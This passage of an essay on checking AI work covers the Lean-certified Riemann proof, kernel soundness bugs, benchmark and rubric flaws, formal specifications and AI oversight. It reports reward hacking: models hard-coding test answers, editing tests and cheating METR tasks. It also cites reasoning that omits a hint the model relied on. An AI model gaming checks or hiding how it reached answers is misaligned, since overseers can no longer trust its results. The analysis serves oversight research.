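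Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who checked the library separately, both used Claude Code, a coding tool built on Claude. This would be worrying if the certification depended on either man's report alone, but anyone with a sufficiently large computer can repeat the work without Claude. Sutherland published the export with instructions for checking it, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides the scripts for Rubinstein's checks.

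### Malicious proofs and bugs in the kernel

Compiling a Lean library can run programs that its author included, for instance to construct parts of a proof automatically. A malicious program could interfere with a kernel running in the same process. The export contains the definitions and proof steps as data, so a checker can read it without running any of the author's code. The people certifying the Riemann proof therefore ran the kernels on the export.

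Lean's developers had dealt with such an attack four months earlier. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the kernel's process could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, including a false one. The developers noted that such programs already had more direct ways to do this, and that their recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs avoided the bug.

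Six days later they fixed a bug that this procedure did not avoid. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel failed to check some parts of certain complicated definitions. Ramana Kumar had already used the bug, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account in skybrian's forum post, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel accepted the false proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. Nanoda inspected the expression that Lean's kernel had missed, but wrongly accepted it. The current version of nanoda no longer had that bug.

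Independent kernels protect against bugs because separately written programs are unlikely to have the same one. Kumar's proof got through because a single proof can exploit a different bug in each program. Checkers can also be less independent than they seem. Lean4lean shared the bug in Lean's kernel because the relevant code was ported from Lean's. So the number of kernels that accepted the Riemann proof is weaker evidence than it would be if their bugs were unrelated and nobody could search for them.

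The certification of the Riemann proof had stronger protection. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that the real solution was a checker with a proof of its own correctness, so he created con-leche. Both con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Users still have to trust set theory and the computers that run the checkers, but that is far less to trust than 17 million lines of code.

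### What the certificate leaves out

Human understanding of the proof has lagged behind the certificate. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a new Lean proof of the same five theorems, with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted it in a five-hour run. Because the statements had not changed, nobody needed to compare the two proofs to know that the shorter one was also valid. But ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that no mathematician had yet read even the short version in full.

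Several people are trying to turn the code into mathematics that others can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with help from three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz's short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) also leaves a necessary bound unproved. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, there are two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI contributed heavily to both and no independent person had fully reviewed either. These gaps don't cast doubt on the Lean theorem, but they show that people can have excellent reasons to believe a theorem long before they can explain why it is true.

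Checking Lean code also doesn't verify a paper published alongside it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, readers could not rely on the Lean check to verify the proof in the paper.

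Other proofs pass the kernel only under extra assumptions. In late November, Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's result to more functions. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but adds three axioms, which are supposed to express theorems from the published literature. Someone still has to check that the axioms match those theorems, because the kernel can't.

The certification also didn't assess Claude. The checks were designed to work even on a dishonest author's proof, so passing them gave no information about the model's honesty. The proof isn't clear evidence for any particular training method either. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't identify which version of Claude Alpöge had used.

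### Reward hacking

Passing the check is almost the same as doing the task for a Lean proof, but not for most software work. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, and the check runs the program on five lists. A program that only stores the sorted versions of those five lists will pass, even though it can't sort any others. If the model can edit the tests, it can also change them so that any program passes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score from the check without doing the intended task.

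Training can make reward hacking more common. A hack that passes gets the same reward as an honest solution, so training reinforces both. If a model's answers to a problem include ten successful hacks for every honest solution, most of the reinforcement goes to the hacks. The average reward rises whether the model is learning to hack or to solve problems honestly, so a trainer who watches only the rewards can't tell which is happening. Faulty benchmark tests also allow hacks, as do rubrics, the lists of criteria used to grade open-ended work that has no exact test.

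Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success.

METR doesn't regard these figures as robust and considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. So 270 hours is a poor estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but the size of the difference suggests that cheating was frequent on the longer tasks. METR could calculate the lower figure only because it had identified the cheating. If a check had missed the cheating during training, the model would have been rewarded for it.

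Cheating a Lean kernel is much harder, since it takes a bug in the kernel. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that models are more honest about mathematics, because they may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

### Whether the skill carries over

Many tasks people want AI to do have no automatic check, so it matters whether skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to them. The evidence from 2026 is thin. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model with that ability might still struggle to plan a wedding. This would fit Wei's prediction that AI will be much smarter at verifiable tasks, but the article presents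 it only as a possibility and cites no measurements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he says this includes making AI better at making AI. He is talking about applying the same training methods to other checkable tasks, so he could be right even if the resulting models were no better at tasks that can't be checked.

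The two Lean proofs give a small hint about what happens to qualities that a check ignores. ITHome reports that only one of the original library's files contained any comments, and the library was over 200 times longer than necessary. A kernel doesn't test for clarity or brevity, and the first version had little of either. Five days later, Claude and the Anthropic researchers released a second edition of the shortened proof, with about 300,000 lines and extensive documentation for human readers. Claude could evidently write more readably when people asked. Nobody will know how well mathematicians can follow the result until they try.

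Training with automatic checks demonstrably makes systems more capable, but not necessarily more trustworthy. GPT-5.6 Sol helped Hulin find a real flaw in Lean's kernel, yet the model's measured time horizon varies enormously depending on whether cheating counts as success. An overseer would have good reason to use it to look for more bugs, since other people can confirm each one, but success at finding bugs wouldn't justify accepting its answers where nobody can check them.

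## Tasks without an exact test of correctness

A logical formula determines in advance which assignments satisfy it, and a theorem stated in Lean determines which proofs count as proofs of it. Requests like "choose a good refrigerator" and "write a sound safety plan" come with no rule for deciding whether an answer is right, although people can still prefer one plan to another. The argument from easy checking depends on such a rule, so it fails for these requests, and anyone who wants to check the work has to find a substitute.

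### Why no complexity class applies

A problem is in NP if a fast verifier can recognise its right answers, which makes sense only if it is already settled which answers are right. For the safety plan, the input might be a description of an AI system and the answer a plan for controlling it, but nobody has specified which pairs of system and plan count as correct. Without that specification, the task isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, so it can't be placed in NP or any harder class.

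A request for a safety plan lacks the exact standard of correctness that even the halting problem has. Every program either halts or runs forever, though people can't always tell which.

*Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, defines "fuzzy tasks" as those with ambiguous or ill-defined objectives, and includes aligning AI with human values among them. It also suggests that if P ≠ NP, people might be able to delegate alignment research to AI models, because checking the solutions would be comparatively easy. But P ≠ NP is a conjecture about problems with exact tests, so it has no bearing on fuzzy tasks. The chapter warns that checking gets harder when an AI system is deceptive, and that "easier than generation" doesn't mean easy. These warnings cover verifiers that are slow or easy to fool, but not the lack of an agreed standard for checking fuzzy tasks.

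Complexity theory doesn't support pessimism here either, because no theorem implies that people are bad at judging safety plans. How well people judge them is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on why there is no exact test of correctness.

### Unwritten, disputed and emergent standards

Sometimes a person has a firm standard but has never written it down. For example, the maintainers of a software project can usually tell whether a change fixes the bug they had in mind, even if the bug report mentions only half of what they would look for. They could write a test, and if it was wrong, they could recognise that and correct it.

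In other cases people have conflicting standards. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) cites a figure of about 0.6 for agreement between expert judges of creative writing, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be noise, which averaging over more judges would reduce. But if one reader values a surprising plot and another values plain prose, averaging their scores produces a standard that neither holds.

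People also sometimes work out their standard only as they see answers. Suppose a customer asks a programmer for an app and gives some vague criteria. The programmer explains a design, and after a long discussion the customer is sure it is wrong but may still be unable to say what would be right. A helpful programmer can point out possibilities the customer hadn't considered, but then the customer's standard comes partly from the person whose work they have to judge. Soundness is supposed to hold whatever the prover does, and it can't if the prover, here the programmer, can change the test. Treating human judgment as an oracle, whose answers are fixed and correct, assumes that this problem doesn't exist.

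One task can involve all three. A couple buying a refrigerator may know how much food it must hold but not have told the shop, disagree about the colour, and discover only after a month that they care about the noise.

### Test suites

Any substitute for an exact test of correctness can be incomplete, meaning it rejects work that people would accept after a careful look, or unsound, meaning it accepts work they would reject. Results from complexity theory may apply to the substitute, but they don't show how well it matches what people wanted.

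When there is no exact test of correctness, programmers often use a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what the programmers expect. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024, uses the test suites of real open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug. Its change must pass the hidden tests that came with the developers' fix and must not break anything that worked before. Before the release, three engineers reviewed each problem to screen out unfair ones.

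OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. The tests for one bug in pylint, a code-checking tool, import a function called "get_annotation". The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
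- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs at once. The benchmark described one of them to the model and tested for all three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for o3, so the rate of faulty problems could be much lower across the whole benchmark. Even so, the faulty problems in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

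Some models passed even unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one problem from Django, a web framework, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it, so its training data evidently contained information about the later release. A pass on such a problem is evidence that the model can recall its training data, but only weak evidence that it can fix bugs.

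OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

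This audit also found failures of soundness, where a suite tested so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

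The standard in these benchmarks was mostly unwritten. This should be the easiest case to repair, since the developers knew what they wanted and engineers could recognise an unfair test once they looked closely. But the developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible fix. Three engineers reviewed each problem in 2024 and still let through at least 82 faulty ones. Only a larger review, aimed at the problems that models kept failing, found them.

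### Written rubrics

A short story has no behaviour to test, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot and developed characters. A language model scores each story against these criteria, and the scores serve as rewards in training.

Motwani and colleagues first showed how this goes wrong with a fixed rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, to write fiction. Its reward climbed steadily to near the maximum, but another judge found no consistent improvement in its stories over those of the untrained model. They also trained models for 200 steps on one criterion each. Performance on the chosen criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Each criterion was a reasonable guide to quality until the model optimised for it too hard, as is usual in reward hacking.

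Their remedy changes both the scoring and the rubric. The model writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the untrained model compares every pair of them on one criterion, and a story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every 100 steps the procedure adds a new criterion. If k criteria are in use and k is greater than 1, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each older one has a weight of

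1 / (2(k − 1)).

With three criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the older two have 1/4 each. A story that beats six of the seven other stories on the newest criterion, three on one older criterion and four on the other gets a reward of about 0.68. The rubric changes before the model has had much time to exploit any one criterion, and because the stories are scored against one another, they can't all get the maximum reward.

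Training with the fixed rubric stalled within a few hundred steps, while this version was still improving after 1,000. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, the method raised the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

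These are good results for training, and they support the claim that a model can judge better than it writes. Motwani and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the quality of the answer a model picks from several of its own, minus the average quality of a single answer. They found a gap for fiction, which was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 4-billion-parameter one. But they used another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to measure quality, so the size of the gap depends on its judgments. The comparisons with people are also relative. They show that the stories improved, but a story can beat a weak rival without being good. Even after training, the 4-billion-parameter model won only 40% of its comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

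Pairwise comparison mattered much less for health advice than for fiction. The new method still produced a 13.4% gain on HealthBench when it used ordinary scores instead. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer lists all of a treatment's side effects. A rubric can capture more of the standard for health advice because more of that standard can be put into words.

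### The work of writing a specification

A more ambitious substitute is a formal specification, which states precisely what an answer must do. A program such as Lean's kernel can then check a proof that the answer meets the specification. But writing the specification is also a generation task.

Wentworth's example is an app developer who outsources one part of the work and gets back a large piece of C code. The developer wants to know whether the code does what they wanted and whether it has security holes. Wentworth sees two problems with the formal verification tools meant to answer these questions. In practice, he says, expressing what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, even if you understand what you want well enough to express it. He would also expect a good security specialist to be very suspicious of the tools' assumptions.

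Even a simple specification is easy to get wrong. Someone might specify a sorting program by requiring that its output be in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. If the specification's author forgets this, a proof checker won't detect the omission. Someone has to find it by comparing the specification with what they wanted, and no exact test exists for that comparison.

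Writing a specification isn't always as much work as in Wentworth's example. Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns sums of powers of whole numbers, takes one sentence to state, and Andrew Wiles's proof of it runs to more than 100 pages. When he published it, mathematicians had been working with that statement for more than three centuries. A specification is worth writing when it is much shorter than the work it governs and people already understand its terms. Few requests for software meet those conditions, and a request for a safety plan is even further from meeting them.

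If writing specifications is laborious, models could do it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, using tasks where they already knew every right answer. In one task, a model was given 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fitted the rule. They scored both with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and drops when right answers are missing or wrong ones are included. The smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested scored 0.60 at judging and 0.26 at listing. The largest, with 24 times as many parameters, scored 0.77 at judging and 0.48 at listing.

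When Chen and colleagues asked the models for a short program that applied the rule, the programs scored about 0.99, so the models understood the rules. Models again did poorly when there was no simple rule to restate. They wrote test suites from descriptions of programming problems, and the researchers ran those suites on 1,560 solutions known to be correct and 904 known to be wrong. The Qwen2.5 suites rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct ones. When the same models judged the solutions directly, they scored between 0.74 and 0.90. Of 164 suites examined more closely, 70% ran properly but failed because their expected outputs were wrong.

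Omissions are also hard for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer can check each entry on a list for errors, but to notice a missing entry, the reviewer has to think of it, which the author failed to do. Models reviewing such lists detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

Most of these experiments used small, older models that answered immediately. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap between judging and listing words fell from 0.26 to 0.01. For test suites, reasoning cut the gap from 0.27 to 0.10 for one of Anthropic's Opus models but didn't help GPT-5.1. The difficulty with lists may therefore largely disappear in stronger models, but some of the difficulty remains with test suites, which are closer to what an overseer needs.

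Chen and colleagues also found that when they discarded every suite that rejected a known correct solution, the remaining suites rejected at most about 5% of the other correct ones. This filter removed between 61 and 95% of the suites, but the researchers could repair many of them by running the correct solution and copying its outputs into the tests. The repaired suites still caught at least about 94% of wrong solutions, so the models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the results. Both steps need a correct solution, which an overseer doesn't have when asking a stronger system for something nobody has yet produced.

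### The dispute over alignment research

Alignment research includes experiments that people can repeat and measure, as well as arguments about how future systems will behave. Researchers disagree about how to judge the arguments. Leike concedes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the best available measure of progress in conceptual work is whether other researchers think there has been any, and that they largely disagree. His plan therefore relies on work that people can improve step by step against some metric. He accepts that any such metric stops being a good guide if people optimise for it too hard, but thinks it can be useful for a while before that.

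Leike also argued that if alignment proposals were no easier to judge than to produce, anyone with a good one would struggle to convince others. A critic in the discussion of his essay expected the opposite problem, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. The critic said the history of philosophy and cryptography has many examples. Formalising an argument doesn't remove the difficulty, because people still need an informal argument that the formal terms match what they care about.

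A defender of Leike's view replied that it is plainly easier to recognise a good encryption method than to invent one, and easier to recognise an attack than to find it. The critic answered with AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack that a good method must resist, and the critic guessed that designing AES itself took perhaps a tenth of that effort. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. The tenth is only a guess, but the critic is right that an expert's quick judgment can depend on criteria that took a whole field years to develop, and alignment researchers have not yet developed theirs. The defender's best answer is that AI could also reduce the effort of developing them.

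They also disagreed about whether more scrutiny would solve the problem. Another critic argued that far more proposals look good than are good, so a system that selects for appearance will almost always produce a bad one. The defender replied that this argument would apply equally to human researchers. In the defender's view, fooling people who look only briefly is easier than doing good work, but it soon becomes harder when they look for longer and informed critics point out flaws. Neither side had measurements. Leike thought unaided people were unlikely to reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, but he was more hopeful about people with AI assistants.

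*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI does AI research, but it also provides some evidence about judging. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent had tested a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal could work.

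The reviewers were confident and gave specific reasons that others can examine. This is evidence that experts can recognise bad research in a field without an exact test, but it is limited because the papers were easy to reject and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had tried to hide or misrepresent anything. The reviewers had also spent months working on the same questions, which someone overseeing a more capable system usually won't have done.

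The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the objections that the experts later raised. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad.

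The 77% agreement between NeurIPS committees that Leike relies on has a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues cite the same kind of experiment for a different result: about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Both results can be true. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 23. Then both reject about 63 papers, and both accept only 13 or 14. Most of their agreement is about which papers to reject, but an overseer who intends to use a system's research depends on the decisions to accept.

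### Evidence that people recognise quality they cannot produce

The strongest defence of judging without an exact test is that people do it constantly. Readers who can't write novels still have favourite ones, and engineers can see that a test suite is unfair even if they didn't write it. The studies of rubrics and test suites found something similar in language models. An overseer can therefore sometimes judge work without a written standard. But most of this evidence concerns work that nobody designed to mislead the judge, and some of it shows only that judges have similar tastes.

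A better experiment would give reviewers a mixture of good and bad proposals without revealing who or what had written them. It would need cases whose quality later became clear for independent reasons, such as a safety method that an attack defeated, or a result that other laboratories could or couldn't repeat. Agreement among the reviewers would not be enough to establish quality, because one flawed argument can persuade them all. Some of the bad proposals should come from authors, human or AI, who were trying to get them accepted. The researchers could then measure how often reviewers accept bad proposals, and whether they do so less often with more time or assistance. Some reviewers should be people who couldn't have produced the good proposals themselves, since overseers will be in that position.

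## Answers without a short proof

A right answer can be slow to check even when there is an exact test of correctness. Suppose someone has specified precisely what a sorting program must do. A single list that comes out in the wrong order proves that the program has a bug, but no single list can prove that it has none, because that claim covers every possible list.

### Claims about every input

If a program takes inputs up to a fixed length and always finishes quickly, the claim "This program has a bug" is in NP. The failing input is the certificate, and the verifier runs the program on it and compares the output with the specification. The claim "This program has no bug" is in coNP, the class of decision problems whose no answers have short certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Here a no answer means that the program has a bug, and the failing input again proves it.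 If the program is correct, the definition doesn't guarantee a short certificate. Without the limits on length and running time, whether the program has a bug can be undecidable.

Swapping yes and no turns every problem in NP into one in coNP. Satisfiability, for example, becomes the question of whether every assignment fails. Whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof is therefore the same open problem as whether NP equals coNP. If the two classes differ, as most theorists expect, some correct programs have no short proof of correctness in any proof system with a polynomial-time verifier. The conjecture that NP ≠ coNP is stronger than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make all three classes equal. But anyone who accepts P ≠ NP because most theorists believe it has nearly as much reason to accept that some right answers can't be checked quickly.

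Many safety claims have the same form as "this program has no bug". Examples are "this model never helps anyone make a nerve agent, whatever the prompt" and "this agent never sends customer data outside the company". One transcript can refute either claim, but if testers try ten thousand times before release and fail to produce one, that is only statistical evidence for the claim. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and an attacker won't choose prompts at random. Tests can also miss the conditions that matter. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a small learned component passed 3,000 random tests that let it run until it settled, but failed a formal check because the model reads its output before it settles.

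### Loop invariants

Someone who knows why a program is correct can often supply a certificate. For a program with a loop, the certificate usually includes a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. This five-line program divides a by b through repeated subtraction, where a and b are whole numbers, a is at least 0 and b is at least 1:

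```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

When the program stops, q should be the quotient and r the remainder, so that a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. If a is 17 and b is 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q counts from 0 to 3, and 17 does equal 3 × 5 + 2. But this tests only one of infinitely many pairs. To cover them all, take this invariant:

a = q × b + r, and r ≥ 0.

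A verifier then needs to check three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start. There q is 0 and r is a, so it reduces to a = a and a ≥ 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. The loop runs only if r ≥ b, so r − b is still at least 0. The new values give (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which equals q × b + r and therefore a.
3. It gives the desired result at the end. The loop stops only when r < b, and together with the invariant this is exactly what the program should achieve.

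The program also has to stop. It does, because r falls by at least 1 on every pass and never goes below 0.

Thinking of the invariant is the difficult part. "r ≥ 0" by itself is true throughout but too weak for item 3. "q ≤ 3" holds for 17 and 5 but fails item 2 in general. An overseer can accept suggestions from a system they don't trust, because an unsuitable invariant fails one of the checks.

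Some short loops have no known certificate. For example, another loop of about this length halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. Nobody has proved that this loop stops for every positive starting number, a claim known as the Collatz conjecture. For large programs, the invariant can also be very long, and item 2 can require difficult mathematics.

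### Finding assertions and verifying them

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formally compare analysing programs with verifying them. They start with a set of possible assertions about programs. An analyser takes a program and returns an assertion from the set. A verifier takes a program and an assertion and answers "true" or "don't know". Both must always finish. A sound analyser returns only assertions that are true of the program, and a sound verifier answers "true" only to those.

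An analyser can always do a verifier's job by analysing the program and checking whether its result implies the given assertion. If the set of assertions is finite, a verifier can also be used as an analyser, by testing every assertion and returning the strongest one that passes. For this to work, the verifier must meet some modest conditions, such as accepting every assertion weaker than one it accepts.

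With infinitely many assertions, a verifier can exist without an equally powerful analyser. Cousot and colleagues use the assertions "this program halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each n, plus one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of them by running the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to find the exact number of steps for every program that halts, and return the always-true assertion for every program that doesn't. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The verifier can do its check because it receives n as well as the program, whereas in Wentworth's halting example it received only a program.

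The theorem is worded as if it covered every infinite set of assertions, but the proof uses only this one, so it shows only that no conversion works for all infinite sets. Some infinite sets are exceptions, such as one whose assertions are all true of every program, since an analyser can return any of them.

The result also doesn't account for running time. Checking that a program halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps counts as possible, and so does trying 2¹⁰⁰ assertions one after another. So the result supports the view that supplied assertions make checking easier, but it doesn't show that an overseer could finish the check in a practical amount of time. Cousot and colleagues also adapt Rice's theorem, a result about undecidable properties of programs. For any nontrivial set of assertions about what programs compute, a sound verifier that meets modest conditions must return "don't know" for some true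 ones.

### Models trained to prove their answers

An AI system can learn to supply a certificate with its answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a system a self-proving model. The model receives an input, gives an answer and then responds to any questions from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. People write the verifier for one task and prove that it is sound, and training changes only the model.

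The verifier's soundness means that, on any input, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. Verifiability is the probability β that the verifier accepts the model's answer when the input comes from a stated distribution. Together, these guarantee that the model is right at least β − s of the time on that distribution. But a user who runs the verifier doesn't need to rely on this average, because soundness applies to the particular answer they receive.

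Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, which means that 18 divides both and no larger number does. That is another claim about every candidate, yet it has a short certificate:

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 18 divides both numbers. The multipliers 4 and −5 are called Bézout coefficients, and every pair of positive whole numbers has them. In this proof system s is 0, so no prover can get a wrong answer accepted.

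The researchers trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none supplied |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

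After training on answers with proofs, the model gave the right answer but a failed proof for more than a third of the pairs, so proving was evidently harder to learn than answering. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its proof, helped but took four million rounds of training. Showing the model some steps of Euclid's algorithm along with the proof worked much better and took only 100,000 rounds. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples had shown.

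Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a later implementation of their reinforcement method. But a self-proving model's verifier, unlike an answer key, also works on new questions, so users can run it themselves.

Euclid's algorithm can produce training proofs for common divisors, but harder problems may have no practical method for producing them. One alternative is to construct a proof first and then the question it answers. For example, multiplying two primes gives a number whose factors are already known. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general skill.

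On inputs unlike those in training, the model may fail to prove its answers much more often. This makes it less useful but not less safe, because the verifier still rejects wrong answers. But this protection covers only what the verifier checks. The method needs a separate model for each task, and a proof about common divisors is no evidence about anything else the model might do.

### Arguments that readers accept

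When no formal certificate is available, people usually ask for a written argument. Mathematicians relied on such arguments long before they had proof checkers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that an ordinary proof is a message, and that mathematicians come to believe it through a social process. A mathematician tries a proof out on colleagues, then referees read it. If it is published, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. Confidence grows as the result survives these steps.

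The process can be slow and can fail. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group whose proofs in topology led to contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. Opinion shifted only when a third group's proof agreed with the American result. A verifier, as complexity theorists define it, would have identified the invalid proof without needing a third group's work.

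They concluded from this that formal verification of programs was bound to fail, because verifications were so long and tedious that nobody would read them, so no social process could give people confidence in them. They also thought that fully automatic verification was out of the question. According to the notes on *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, the paper makes excellent observations but attacks a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is now strong evidence against the general claim that people can't have confidence in proofs they can't read. It is weaker evidence about ordinary software, which changes constantly and rarely has a two-line specification.

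Their logical objection has held up better. Translating informal requirements into a formal specification is itself an informal step, so no formal proof can cover it.

The social process is a poor substitute for a certificate when an AI system can produce arguments faster than people can read them. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians were publishing 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignored. An argument that nobody has tried to restate or use has gone through hardly any of the process, however convincing it looks. Even careful readers can miss a flaw, especially one the author has tried to hide.

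### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a proof but has no fixed rules for when one sentence validly follows from another, and the model may have reached its answer some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but also that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

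Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether individual steps affect the answer. They gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about made-up names. Each question required two to six lookups, and the model had to write down the result of every one. The test then had three stages:

1. Change one fact so that one of the steps produces a different name, run the model again, and record its internal activity where it writes that name.
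2. Insert this recorded activity into the original run at the corresponding step, without changing the visible text.
3. Check whether the final answer changes to the one that the different name would lead to.

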